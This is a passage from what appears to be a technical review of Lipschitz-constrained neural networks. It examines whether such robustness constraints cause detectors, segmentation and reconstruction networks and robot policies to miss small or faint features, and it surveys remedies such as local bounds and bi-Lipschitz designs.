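The choice of detector also matters. In an appendix, Lébé and colleagues apply the same approach to FCOS, a detector that predicts boxes without starting from preset ones. On LARD, the constrained version scored 88.8 on unaltered images, against 96.5 for the standard one. On KITTI the scores were 74.7 and 78.7. The constrained FCOS was also much more robust on LARD, scoring 82.4 under the vanishing attack, against 5.2 for the standard version. Its constraint covers all but the last few layers that predict boxes, whereas LipSSD's whole box head is unconstrained. The extra loss on LARD may therefore come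 from less accurate boxes, which lower the score most when objects are small, rather than from missed runways.

Neither the main results nor the appendix gives scores by object size, so LipSSD could still miss more of the smallest runways than the standard detector does. If these runways made up a tenth of the total and LipSSD found 3 per cent fewer of them, its overall recall would fall by only 0.3 points. The 3-point loss on KITTI could likewise be spread evenly across objects or come mostly from distant pedestrians.

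### Scores by size for adversarially trained detectors

Results by object size do exist for detectors made robust by adversarial training. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) trained three detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They used ℓ∞ attacks of up to 4/255 and backbones pretrained for robustness. COCO's standard evaluation separates small, medium and large objects, where small means an area below 32 by 32 pixels.

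On unaltered images, adversarial training lowered FCOS's average precision from 26.4 to 16.4 for small objects and from 54.4 to 40.8 for large ones. These scores are averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5 and higher. The drop was larger in points for large objects, but larger as a share of the original score for small ones, at 38 per cent against 25 per cent. The other two detectors' scores fell similarly, by 36 to 38 per cent for small objects and 20 to 23 per cent for large ones.

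Robustness training reduced detection of small objects the most in proportional terms, the more relevant measure of how much of its ability to find small objects a detector loses. This result may not carry over to Lipschitz constraints, which limit the response to every change of a given ℓ2 length, not just to those an ℓ∞ attack can produce. But it shows that an overall score can hide a large difference between object sizes, and that this difference can be measured without new data.

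### Certificates for every pixel

Segmentation has something that LipSSD lacks, a certificate for the output. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, constrained a whole segmentation network based on DeepLabV3, a standard design. The network produces a list of class scores for each pixel, so each pixel i has its own margin and its own certified radius Rᵢ, computed as for a classifier. But an attacker who can change any one of a thousand pixels may not be able to change them all together. An attack of length ε moves the full list of scores by at most L·ε, and changing pixel i uses at least L·Rᵢ of that. The scores of different pixels are separate entries in the list, so the squares of these costs add up. An attack can change a set of pixels only if

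ΣRᵢ² ≤ ε², summing over the pixels in the set.

The method finds the largest number of pixels that can change at once by sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squared radii, smallest first, until the next one would push the sum above ε². Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09, and ε is 0.1. Each pixel is vulnerable on its own. The first two squares add up to 0.0061, but the third would bring the sum to 0.0110, above the limit of 0.01, so at most two of the four pixels can change at once.

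The same calculation shows why small regions get weak guarantees. If each of n pixels has a radius of R, changing them all takes an attack of length at least R√n. With R = 0.01, this bound is 2 for a region of 40,000 pixels but only 0.2 for one of 400. A small region needs larger margins at each pixel for the same guarantee.

On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the certificates guaranteed that 81.8 per cent of pixels would keep their correct class under any attack of length 0.1, and 77.3 per cent under any attack of length 0.17. A method based on randomised smoothing guaranteed 83.1 and 84.8 per cent, but took about a minute per image, compared with a tenth of a second.

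The guarantee was far weaker for people, who cover few pixels. For segmentation, a class's IoU is the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class divided by the number that belong to it in either the prediction or the true labels. An attacker can lower it by making the model miss person pixels or label other pixels as a person, and Massena and colleagues search for the split between the two that lowers it most. Without an attack, the IoU for "person" was 47.4 per cent. The guaranteed minimum fell to 31.8 per cent for attacks of length 0.01, 11.4 per cent at 0.05 and 3.8 per cent at 0.1.

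These figures are lower bounds, since the calculation assumes that an attacker can change the scores in any direction, up to the permitted length. They show that the network has little margin on small regions, which isn't apparent from its certified accuracy of 81.8 per cent for the whole image. They don't mean that the network would ignore a person's removal, since a change of length 0.1 is too small to erase even one pixel that differs from its background by 0.1 in each colour channel.

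### What segmentation networks lose without an attack

The clean results on Cityscapes contain a stronger hint of trouble with small objects than any of the detection results. Massena and colleagues trained a Lipschitz network for accuracy, using a high temperature, and compared it with an unconstrained network of the same architecture. The constrained network's pixel accuracy was 2.3 points lower (92.1 against 94.4 per cent), but its mean IoU, which gives every class equal weight, was nearly 13 points lower (51.8 against 64.6 per cent).

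A gap this uneven suggests that the constraint did most harm to classes that cover few pixels. Missing half of a class that makes up 1 per cent of the image lowers pixel accuracy by half a point, but it lowers that class's IoU by at least 50 points. In street scenes, these classes include thin or small objects, such as poles and traffic lights, and also trains, which are large but appear so seldom that the network has few examples to learn from. Without a class-by-class comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from small size and how much from rarity.

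High temperature did not close the gap, which suggests that the loss function is not the only cause. It also left the network's margins too small for useful certificates. The certified results above come from networks trained for more robustness.

### Polyps and other lesions

A missed lesion is the error that matters most in the X-ray example. Massena and colleagues studied a related error in photographs of the bowel, where a network had to mark polyps, which are growths that can become cancerous. They certified an upper bound on the false-negative rate, the share of polyp pixels that the network misses. Averaged over the test images, this bound was 61 per cent under an attack of length 0.1 and 87 per cent at 0.3. For one image shown in the paper, the bound was 14 per cent at 0.25.

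The R√n rule predicts such variation between images if polyps differ in size, but the margins differ too, and the results don't separate the two effects. The false-negative rate is also computed over pixels rather than whole polyps. A network that traces one large polyp well and misses two tiny ones can therefore have a low rate if the pixels of all three are pooled.

In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) instead combined randomised smoothing with an off-the-shelf denoising model. They evaluated this method on five medical datasets using mean IoU and the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. Both scores depend on overlapping area, so neither directly gives the share of small lesions found. There appears to be no published comparison of constrained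 and unconstrained networks on lesions grouped by size. This is a serious gap because papers on certified robustness often cite medicine as a reason for the work.

### Measuring recall by size and contrast

Over-smoothing means responding too weakly to a relevant change to alter the output as it should. If a constrained detector over-smooths, the gap between its recall (the share of true objects it finds) and an ordinary detector's would widen as objects became smaller or fainter. Researchers could test for this by grouping objects by the ℓ2 length of the change that would erase them. Grouping by area alone would mix high-contrast objects, such as a bright distant headlight, with low-contrast ones, such as a grey coat in fog.

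The two detectors would need the same architecture, resolution, training images and data augmentation, and neither could be pretrained. Their recall should be compared at the same number of false alarms per image, because lowering a detector's confidence threshold can always raise its recall. Repeating the comparison with a looser overlap requirement, such as an IoU of 0.3, would show how many of the apparent misses are badly placed boxes. Training the constrained detector at several temperatures would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the layers.

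LARD is well suited to this. Bougacha and colleagues store the aircraft's position for every image, which gives the distance to each runway and therefore its approximate size in the image. They also render the same scenarios with five sources of imagery, so a runway's colour and texture change while its size stays nearly fixed. With 300 runways in a group and recall near 80 per cent, the standard error of recall is about 2.3 percentage points. The test set has roughly 52,000 images, enough for much finer comparisons.

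Researchers can't tell from recall alone whether a missed object produced a weak response or a strong one that still fell short. To find out, they could paste the same object into a scene at increasing contrast and measure how far the class scores move at its location. If the scores move nearly as far as the Lipschitz bound allows and the detector still reports background, the bound is too tight for the margin the detector needs there. If they move much less than the bound allows, the layers or the training have weakened the signal, and loosening the bound may not be the best remedy.

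## Outputs that must follow a narrow feature

A classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, so it can shrink all its scores to satisfy any Lipschitz bound. A regression network can't rescale its outputs this way because they must match target values. If the bound is too low for the output to change as much as the target does, no loss function or choice of layers can correct the error. LipSSD avoids the problem by leaving its box-regression head unconstrained.

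Suppose a network must estimate the diameter of the largest nodule on an X-ray, in millimetres. The correct answer is 10 for the X-ray with the nodule and 0 for the copy with the nodule painted out. The two images are 1.0 apart, so if L = 1, the outputs can differ by at most 1, and the network is wrong by at least 4.5 mm on one of them. If the diameter were in centimetres, the outputs would need to differ by only 1, which L = 1 allows. So how restrictive a given L is depends on the units of the input and output.

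Rescaling inside the software has the same effect. *TACO* (2025) trains a policy for acrobatic flight and limits the spectral norm of each layer to k, but it rescales the inputs before the first layer and the outputs after the last. With n layers, the Lipschitz constant is at most kⁿ times the product of the two scalings' norms. Multiplying the outputs by 10 makes this bound ten times larger, even if k stays at 1.

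### The error that a bound forces

Let the target depend on a single number x. It is 0 everywhere except for a bump of height h and width w, which peaks in the middle. Let g be any L-Lipschitz function, and let e be its largest error. At the peak, g must be at least h − e. At the edge of the bump, where the target is 0, g can be at most e. These two points are w/2 apart, so

h − 2e ≤ L · w/2,

which rearranges to

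e ≥ (h − L · w/2)/2.

For h = 1, w = 0.1 and L = 1, the error is at least 0.475 somewhere. A constant output of 0.5 has a maximum error of 0.5, so varying the output with x can reduce the maximum error by at most 0.025.

The forced error disappears once L reaches 2h/w, which is 20 here. L = 20 is enough to follow a triangular bump exactly, because its sides have a slope of 20. A bump shaped like one period of a cosine has steeper sides and needs L = 31.4. If the sides are vertical, every continuous function is wrong by at least h/2 near the jump, however large L is.

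Training usually minimises the average squared error, which is even less kind to a narrow bump. For the triangle, the best L-Lipschitz fit is another triangle with sides of slope L and the same area, so its peak is only √(L·h·w/2):

| L | Lowest possible value of the largest error | Peak of the least-squares fit | Width of the least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
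| 10 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

At L = 1, the fit misses the peak by 0.78 and spreads the bump over more than four times its true width. But its average squared error over an interval of length 1 is 0.02, so a test score that averages over all inputs could look good while the network misses most of the one feature it was meant to follow.

The same argument applies to images. If two inputs are d apart and their correct outputs differ by h, a network with Lipschitz constant L has an error of at least (h − L·d)/2 on one of them. For the faint 3-by-3 patch, d is 0.52. If adding the patch should change the output by 1, a network with L = 1 has an error of at least 0.24 on the image with the patch or the one without it. The bound reaches zero at about L = 1.9.

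A real network may need a higher nominal bound than this, because the product of layer norms is a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and constrained ReLU networks can't follow a triangle at full slope. GroupSort networks don't have this slope limitation. Tan and Wu (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, prove that GroupSort layers with a spectral norm of 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz target, which earlier work had left open. So with suitable layers, only the bump inequality limits the fit in principle, although training may still fail to find the best fit.

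### Learned shapes

A neural field stores a shape as a function. In *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022) trained a network to map the coordinates of a point and a code t to the signed distance from the point to a shape's surface. In the simplest case, t = 0 stands for one shape and t = 1 for another, and intermediate values should give a gradual blend of the two. An ordinary network can fit both shapes and still produce meaningless ones in between, so Liu and colleagues wanted the output to change slowly with t.

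The Lipschitz constant L that the network needs depends on the shapes. The two codes are 1 apart, so if the signed distance at some point differs by h between the shapes, the network is wrong there by at least (h − L)/2 for one of them. Liu and colleagues tested two pairs of two-dimensional shapes with the same fixed constant, and the network fit only one pair. They conclude that a fixed bound needs extensive tuning for each new set of shapes.

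Their solution is to learn the Lipschitz constant. Each layer gets its own adjustable limit, and the loss includes α times the product of all the limits, where α is a small positive number. Training raises a limit when this improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, and lowers it otherwise. They tried several other penalties first. Summing the squared layer norms required a new α whenever the number of layers changed. Summing the logarithms of the limits gave a penalty with no minimum, and one layer's limit was still shrinking after a week of training.

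A learned Lipschitz constant L can still flatten a narrow feature. In the bump example, with squared error averaged over an interval of length 1, α = 0.001 gives L = 7.8 and a peak of 0.62, while α = 0.0001 gives L = 17.8 and a peak of 0.94. If the interval were ten times as long, the same bump would count a tenth as much in the average, and α = 0.0001 would flatten it as badly as 0.001 does here. Learning L therefore means choosing α instead, and if α is too large, rare features are flattened first.

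Penalising the slope at sampled points avoids a global limit, but the network can still change steeply elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues penalised the slope only at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3, the network became flat at those two codes, and much of the change occurred between 0 and 1/3.

They also tested shape completion by deleting half the points of each test shape and searching for the code that best fitted the rest. The learned constant lowered the average distance between the completed and true shapes from 0.0343 to 0.0013, and the largest distance from 0.344 to 0.127. The drop in the largest distance is reassuring because a missing thin part would increase it. However, the search with the ordinary network often got stuck at a poor code, so the gain is stronger evidence that smoothness helps the search than that fine detail survives.

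### Image reconstruction

In medical imaging, networks are often constrained to make an algorithm converge rather than to make it robust. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan is faster if the scanner takes fewer measurements, but then many images fit the data. One family of methods alternates between adjusting the image to fit the measurements and cleaning it up with a network, until the image stops changing. If the network can amplify differences between images, this process may never converge.

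Pramanik and Jacob (2021), in *Improved Model Based Deep Learning Using Monotone Operator Learning (MOL)*, guarantee convergence by writing the clean-up step as F(x) = x − H(x), where H is a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 − m, for some m between 0 and 1. For any two images x and y, the inner product of x − y with F(x) − F(y) is then at least

‖x − y‖² − (1 − m) · ‖x − y‖² = m · ‖x − y‖².

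An operator with this property is called strongly monotone, and the alternating steps converge if they are short enough. For very short steps, the final image changes by at most λ/m times the change in the measurements, where λ is the weight given to the measurements. A smaller m gives the network more freedom but raises this limit. For example, raising the constant of H from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the limit five times as large.

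Spectral normalisation satisfies the condition but leaves H much less sensitive than it is allowed to be. Pramanik and Jacob therefore replaced it with an estimate of the local constant. At each reconstructed image, a few steps of gradient ascent search for the small change that H amplifies most, and the training loss penalises the amplification. This kept the estimated constant near 0.9. They measured image quality in decibels (dB), where a drop of 3 dB means roughly twice the average squared error:

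| Method | 4 times faster scan | 6 times faster scan |
|---|---|---|
| SENSE, a classical method with no neural network | 37.39 | 34.04 |
| Spectral normalisation | 38.31 | 35.19 |
| Penalty on the estimated local constant | 40.75 | 37.71 |
| Unconstrained network, fixed number of steps | 41.02 | 37.98 |

At the lower speed, spectral normalisation kept a quarter of the unconstrained network's advantage over the classical method, while the local penalty kept 93 per cent. Most of the lost advantage therefore came from how spectral normalisation enforces the bound rather than from the need for a constant below 1. The comparison is small, with scans of nine people and 30 test images. It also has no perfect control, since the same iteration diverged when H had no constraint, and the unconstrained network in the table ran for a fixed ten steps instead.

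The local penalty weakens the guarantee. Gradient ascent can miss the worst direction and so underestimate the Lipschitz constant, and a penalty during training doesn't ensure that the constant stays below 1 on a new patient's scan.

Decibel scores are also insensitive to small details. Suppose a 5-by-5-pixel lesion differs from its surroundings by 0.1 in a 256-by-256-pixel image. Erasing the lesion from a reconstruction that scores 41.02 dB would lower the score by only 0.2 dB, less than the gap between the last two rows of the table. Pramanik and Jacob's results show that a tight constraint lowers overall quality, but they don't show whether lesions disappear.

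Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) enforce the constraint differently in *Prompting Lipschitz-constrained network for multiple-in-one sparse-view CT reconstruction*. They reconstruct computed tomography (CT) images from X-rays taken at as few as 60 angles. They argue that directly limiting the filter weights weakens a network and degrades its images. Their clean-up network instead filters the image, shrinks every filtered value towards zero by a threshold and converts the result back into an image. A second network sets the thresholds separately for each part of the image. They prove that the clean-up network is Lipschitz and report better reconstructions than those from the existing methods they tested.

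However, Shi and colleagues count a network as Lipschitz if it has any finite constant, so their results don't show that limiting the constant to 1 doesn't hurt performance. Thresholding can also erase a weak signal, even when the network has no tight Lipschitz bound. With a threshold of 0.2, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.1 and 0.15 becomes 0. The operation has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, yet it removes every filtered value below the threshold. Faint detail survives only if the second network lowers the threshold where that detail occurs.

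### Where smoothness helps control

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which turns an agent's observations into actions, by trial and error. In many methods, the policy is a network called the actor, and a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward an action will bring. The actor learns by following the critic's gradient, so it learns badly if that gradient is erratic.

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, found that deeper actors and critics often learned worse than shallow ones on 15 simulated control tasks. The deeper critic had a higher loss even on its training data, so overfitting was not the cause, and its gradients grew and spiked. With spectral normalisation, deep networks trained stably and beat two leading methods of the time on most tasks. But Bjorck and colleagues left the first and last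 layers of each network unconstrained, so neither the actor nor the critic had a fixed Lipschitz bound. Their result shows that smoothing the middle layers helps training, but leaves open how an agent would behave if a tight bound covered the whole policy.

Spectral normalisation was less effective in a related problem, learning directly from camera images. Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, traced failures there to image features that changed erratically from one position to the next. Shifting the images randomly during training fixed this. In an offline experiment, features learned without the shifts were 2.85 times as sensitive to small changes in the image. To test whether limiting sensitivity would work just as well, they replaced the shifts with spectral normalisation of the last convolution. This clearly helped in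 some cases but scored below random shifts. They conclude that low sensitivity is a by-product of good features and not what makes them good.

In predictive control, a network forecasts how a system will respond to each possible action, and the controller picks the action with the best forecast. Tan and Wu tested this method on a simulated chemical reactor. When the training data contained noise, a controller with a Lipschitz-constrained network outperformed one with an ordinary network, whose Lipschitz constant could be several orders of magnitude higher. The constraint suits this problem because the equations they assume for the system are smooth, so sharp changes in the training data are mostly noise.

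Legged robots are harder to model because the forces change abruptly whenever a foot meets the ground. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) reports that a Lipschitz MLP, apparently the kind Liu and colleagues introduced, collapsed during training under tight bounds at each of two penalty strengths that differed by a factor of 100. The paper's own network converged under the same bounds, so the collapse was due to the Lipschitz MLP's design or training, not to the bounds alone.

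### Robot policies

Limiting a policy's sensitivity also has a practical use in robotics. Simulated motors can follow any command instantly, so policies trained in simulation learn to send rapidly changing commands that make a real robot shake. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested remedies on a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot. They applied spectral normalisation to every layer of the policy and multiplied the last layer by a coefficient that sets the Lipschitz bound on the policy's average action.

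In simulation, lowering the coefficient from 1.0 to 0.2 more than halved the jumps in torque between time steps, from 21.3 to 9.3. The error in following the commanded speed rose slightly, from 0.0035 to 0.0039. At 0.1, the policy failed to learn. Shin and colleagues suggest that such a low value restricts the robot's exploration too much, so a good policy might still exist under that bound.

On the real robot, the unconstrained policy vibrated and couldn't walk. The other methods all walked, with these squared errors in speed:

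| Command | Reward for smooth motion | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Turn | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Walk and turn | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.055 |

Spectral normalisation had the largest error each time, although both it and the gradient penalty stopped the visible vibration. The ranking is uncertain because each test lasted only five seconds and the errors varied by more than their averages. Still, Shin and colleagues describe a trade-off between smoothness and accuracy.

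Some tasks need a policy that changes sharply. For example, the best policy for swinging a pendulum upright with a weak motor abruptly reverses the torque at certain boundaries. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) compares an ordinary policy with one whose Lipschitz constant is at most 4. The torque ranges from −1 to 1, so the bounded policy's inputs must change by at least 0.5 to reverse it fully. The bound barely affected the reward, which was −157 with it and −153 without it. The pendulum probably spends little time near the boundaries, so a weaker torque there does little harm. According to the paper, excessive regularisation probably rules out every good policy.

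The sensitivity of trained policies varies widely between tasks. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) measured it with three architectures and two training methods. The average Lipschitz constants were between 0.2 and 1.3 for pushing a T-shaped block, between 1.3 and 1.9 for hanging up a tool, and between 11 and 15 for a set of kitchen tasks. A bound of 2 would not affect the policies for the first two tasks but would force every kitchen policy to be much less sensitive. The kitchen tasks may not need such high sensitivity, since a smoother policy might also succeed. The units may also differ between tasks, which would make the constants hard to compare.

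Even within one task, a robot may need to react sharply in some situations and smoothly in others. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that a single global Lipschitz constant can't suit every region and can prevent a policy from reaching the optimum. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) says that setting a separate limit for every region isn't feasible. It builds on a method that penalises the policy's sensitivity to changes between the current state and nearby ones, so the policy can stay sensitive where the reward justifies the penalty.

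### Reacting to contact

A low bound can delay a reaction as well as weaken it. Suppose a foot slips, the correct action changes by 1, and the sensor readings drift from their normal values at 5 units per second. With L = 2, the action can't change by 1 until the readings have moved by 0.5, which takes a tenth of a second, or five steps for a policy that acts 50 times per second. With L = 10, it takes one step. The choice of sensors can matter as much as the bound. If a contact sensor jumps by 1 on impact, even L = 1 allows the full reaction at once.

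Limiting a policy's sensitivity can also make a robot respond to contact in the wrong way. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, study a humanoid whose policy sets a target angle for each joint, while a simple controller pulls the joint towards the target like a spring. For one joint, the stiffness that someone pushing it would feel is

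K · (1 − α · J),

where K is the stiffness of the spring, J is the rate at which the policy's output changes with the joint's angle, and α is a fixed scale, here 0.25. If the policy ignores the push, J is 0 and the joint is as stiff as the spring. To be softer, the policy has to move the target in the direction of the push. Reducing the stiffness to a fifth of K takes J = 3.2, which a Lipschitz bound of 2 forbids. A robot that should give way when someone bumps into it therefore needs a sensitive policy.

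He and Nakamura found that a Lipschitz bound of 2 was close to the lowest at which their robot stayed stable. At this bound, the robot still reacted to a sudden push at the pelvis much like one trained to be stiff. They therefore limited the stiffness itself, with a separate limit for each direction. When they dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to the real robot's right hand, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the stiffness limit, compared with 2.4 seconds for a policy with no Lipschitz constraint.

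Settling time measures how long the hand keeps swinging, not how soon the policy first reacts. A Lipschitz bound could plausibly delay the policy's first reaction to a contact or slip, but there appears to be no published experiment that tightens the bound step by step and times that reaction.

### Small objects lost without any bound

An agent may miss a small object for reasons unrelated to a Lipschitz bound. For example, many world models, which learn to predict what an agent will observe next, are trained to reconstruct each video frame, and the training signal for an object grows with the number of pixels it covers. A ball of 4 by 4 pixels fills 0.4 per cent of a 64-by-64 frame, so a model can leave it out and still reconstruct the frame almost perfectly.

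*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct this bias with an attention module that selects the parts of the frame worth modelling. The module learns from two signals, one favouring regions that reveal which action the agent took and the other favouring content that stays the same within an episode but differs between episodes. A ball swinging on a string from a cup fits neither signal, because the agent moves it only indirectly and it never stays still. The model lost track of the ball, and the agent scored 98 and 114 out of a possible 1,000 with two kinds of distracting video in the background.

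When Zhang and colleagues also trained the attention module to predict the reward, the scores rose to 303 and 304. The attention mechanism and the size of the ball were unchanged, so the training signal accounted for much of the failure. An agent that had to reach a fixed target scored 690 when the background frames came in random order but only 391 when they played as a continuous video, because the attention module focused on the video instead of the target. Zhang and colleagues also note that their 8-by-8 attention grid can be too coarse for tiny objects. They describe no Lipschitz constraint that could explain these failures.

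Cetin and colleagues saw a similar failure in critics that also had no Lipschitz bound. Critics trained without random shifts overfitted to the images and relied less on the agent's actions, which make up a far smaller part of the input. When the action changed, their estimates varied only about a third as much as those of critics trained with shifts.

Researchers can attribute a missed object to a Lipschitz bound only if a matched unconstrained model finds it. They can then retrain the constrained model at several values of L. If removing the object changes the input by a distance d and should change the output by h, the bound forces an error only when L is below h/d. An error that persists well above that value comes from the layers or the training.

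## Remedies that restore sensitivity where the task needs it

Raising the Lipschitz bound L lets a network respond more strongly to a small feature, but also to noise of the same norm, and the certified radius shrinks unless the margins grow as fast as L. Orthogonal layers, a higher training temperature, data augmentation and learned constants can each recover some sensitivity, but the same bound still applies to every input and every direction of change. More selective remedies use a separate bound near each input, guarantee a minimum response, measure changes with a different distance metric, or split the network into sensitive and stable parts.

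### A separate bound for each input

A certificate for one image needs only a local bound that holds inside the ball it covers, so steep regions elsewhere don't have to affect the bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes such bounds for a trained network without changing its weights.

The method works forward through the layers for a ball of radius ε around the input. It bounds how fast each unit's value can change with the input and multiplies this bound by ε to get the range of values the unit can take inside the ball. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(20x − 60) has a slope of 20 wherever x is above 3. In a ball of radius 1 around x = 0, the number inside the ReLU stays between −80 and −40, so the unit is off throughout and its slope of 20 doesn't enter the bound. Smaller slope bounds in one layer then narrow the ranges in the next. The method also accounts for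 how the units of successive layers interact, which a product of layer norms ignores.

If L(x, ε) is the resulting bound, the certified radius at x is the smaller of ε and M/(√2·L(x, ε)). A larger ball includes more steep regions, which raises L(x, ε), so it helps to try several values of ε and keep the largest certified radius.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested this on MNIST digits, using a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with a gradient penalty. The product of its layer norms was 236.43. Over 20 sampled inputs, the mean certified radius from the local bounds was 6.14 times the mean radius from that product. For a margin of 10, the product gives a certified radius of 0.03, and 6.14 times that is 0.18.

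Locality may account for only part of this gain, because the comparison also replaces a crude calculation with a better one. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' small classifier, the crude calculation loosened the bound far more than using a global constant did. Locality can matter much more in deep networks. When Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the ball from a radius of 5 to 1/3,125 for a 30-layer network with random weights, the bound fell by many orders of magnitude until it nearly matched the network's slope at the centre.

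Local certification requires a new calculation for every input and every ε, whereas a global constant requires only one. The computation time grows in proportion to the network's depth, and the published method handles only plain feedforward networks, not convolutional ones. When ε is large, the local bound is close to the global one, so the extra computation tightens the bound only slightly.

Two close inputs with different labels still conflict under local bounds. The images with and without the faint 3-by-3 patch are 0.52 apart, so valid radii for the two can add up to at most 0.52. Local bounds do change how the network can reach that limit. It could hold a margin of 5 throughout a ball of radius 0.2 around each image and switch its answer in the gap of 0.12 between them. The difference between the two scores would then change by 10 over a distance of 0.12, a slope of 83. A global certificate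 would divide the margin of 5 by that slope and get a radius of 0.06, while a local one could certify the full 0.2.

A network with L = 1 could also certify these two images, but its margins on them would average at most 0.37, and ordinary cross-entropy does little to preserve margins that small. Local bounds allow both large margins and useful certificates, but getting both still depends on training the network to be flat near its data. Xu and Sivaranjani leave the use of their bounds in training to future work.

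Their method can also bound how much the output changes when only chosen input values change, which they suggest for control systems. The same calculation could prove that a classifier misses a feature. If L₂₇ is the bound for the patch's 27 values and √2 · L₂₇ · 0.52 is below the margin, no change of length 0.52 or less to the patch can alter the prediction. If removing the patch should alter the prediction, the calculation has proved that the classifier makes an error.

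### A guaranteed minimum response

An upper bound allows a network to ignore a change completely. A bi-Lipschitz function has a lower bound as well:

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖, with L₁ above 0.

A simple way to build a network that responds to every change in its input is to use residual layers x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. Since g can cancel at most a share c of any change, each layer multiplies the length of the change by between 1 − c and 1 + c. This range widens quickly with depth. Ten layers with c = 0.5 guarantee only that the output changes by between about 0.001 and 58 times the length of the input change.

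Kinoshita and Toyoizumi avoid this by controlling the whole function at once. They start with a network G(y) that is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. Non-negative weights between its hidden layers and suitable activations ensure this. For each input x, the model finds the y that maximises

⟨y, x⟩ − G(y) − ‖y‖²/(2β),

where ⟨y, x⟩ is the inner product, and outputs f(x) = y + αx.

At the maximum the gradient is zero, so x = ∇G(y) + y/β. Now take a second input x′ with solution y′, subtract the two equations and take the inner product with y − y′. Convexity makes the term from G non-negative, which leaves

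⟨x − x′, y − y′⟩ ≥ ‖y − y′‖²/β.

Therefore y moves at most β times as far as x, and never against the direction of x's movement. With αx added, the output changes by at least α and at most α + β times the change in the input. When α and β are both 0.5, the faint patch changes the output by between 0.26 and 0.52.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi compared network designs by fitting a function that jumps at x = 0, with each network's Lipschitz bound set to 50. An ideal network would reach a slope of 50 at the jump. Their own design reached 99.9 per cent of that slope, spectral normalisation reached 32.5 per cent, and six other designs reached between 7 and 26 per cent.

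The model must solve an optimisation problem for every input. Even with a shortcut for training, one iteration takes roughly ten times as much computation as for an ordinary network. The model can also represent only gradients of convex functions, so it cannot represent even a simple rotation. A variant that needs less computation enforces the two bounds for chosen input variables and leaves the others unconstrained. This could suit a task whose small but important inputs are known in advance.

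### Why the decision can still ignore the feature

A bi-Lipschitz function never gives two different inputs the same output, so it can't compress the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into ten class scores. Designers therefore apply the lower bound only to the feature extractor, which *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) defines as the network without its output layer. The output layer can still discard information that the extractor preserved.

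In the extreme case, an extractor copies its input, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1, the best possible values. If the output layer computes only the average brightness, the classifier still gives the same answer to any two images with the same average, even if only one shows a nodule. Jacobsen and colleagues built a reversible classifier with the same weakness. It lost no information but gave identical scores to photographs of different things.

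A lower bound also applies to noise. With limits of 0.5 and 1, the features can respond at most twice as strongly to a nodule as to noise of the same length. Raising the lower limit towards the upper one keeps the nodule from disappearing but makes the extractor's responses to the two changes more similar in strength, so the output layer has to do more to separate them. None of these extractors guarantees a response in the decision itself, which would require a lower bound on the difference between two class scores for a specified set of relevant changes.

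### Feature collapse in uncertainty estimation

A lower bound is more directly useful where distances between features are the output. Some methods estimate a network's uncertainty by comparing an input's features with those of the training data. In feature collapse, an unfamiliar input gets nearly the same features as a familiar one, so the method reports high confidence. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives feature collapse as a possible reason why such methods had not matched ensembles, which compare the answers of several separately trained networks.

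van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, traced the problem to training. They studied Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the data, placed on top of a network's features. Without a constraint, the training objective pushed distant inputs onto the features of training points. Their method, DUE, makes the extractor roughly preserve distances. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes the purpose of the lower bound as preventing unwanted invariance to meaningful differences, which is also the worry about small features.

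According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), DUE and two similar methods, SNGP and DDU, all rely on spectral normalisation of residual layers. This normalisation can make a signal vanish in a plain stack of layers, but in a residual layer the skip connection preserves the signal by adding the layer's input to its output. Recent work, including *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026), still uses this approach.

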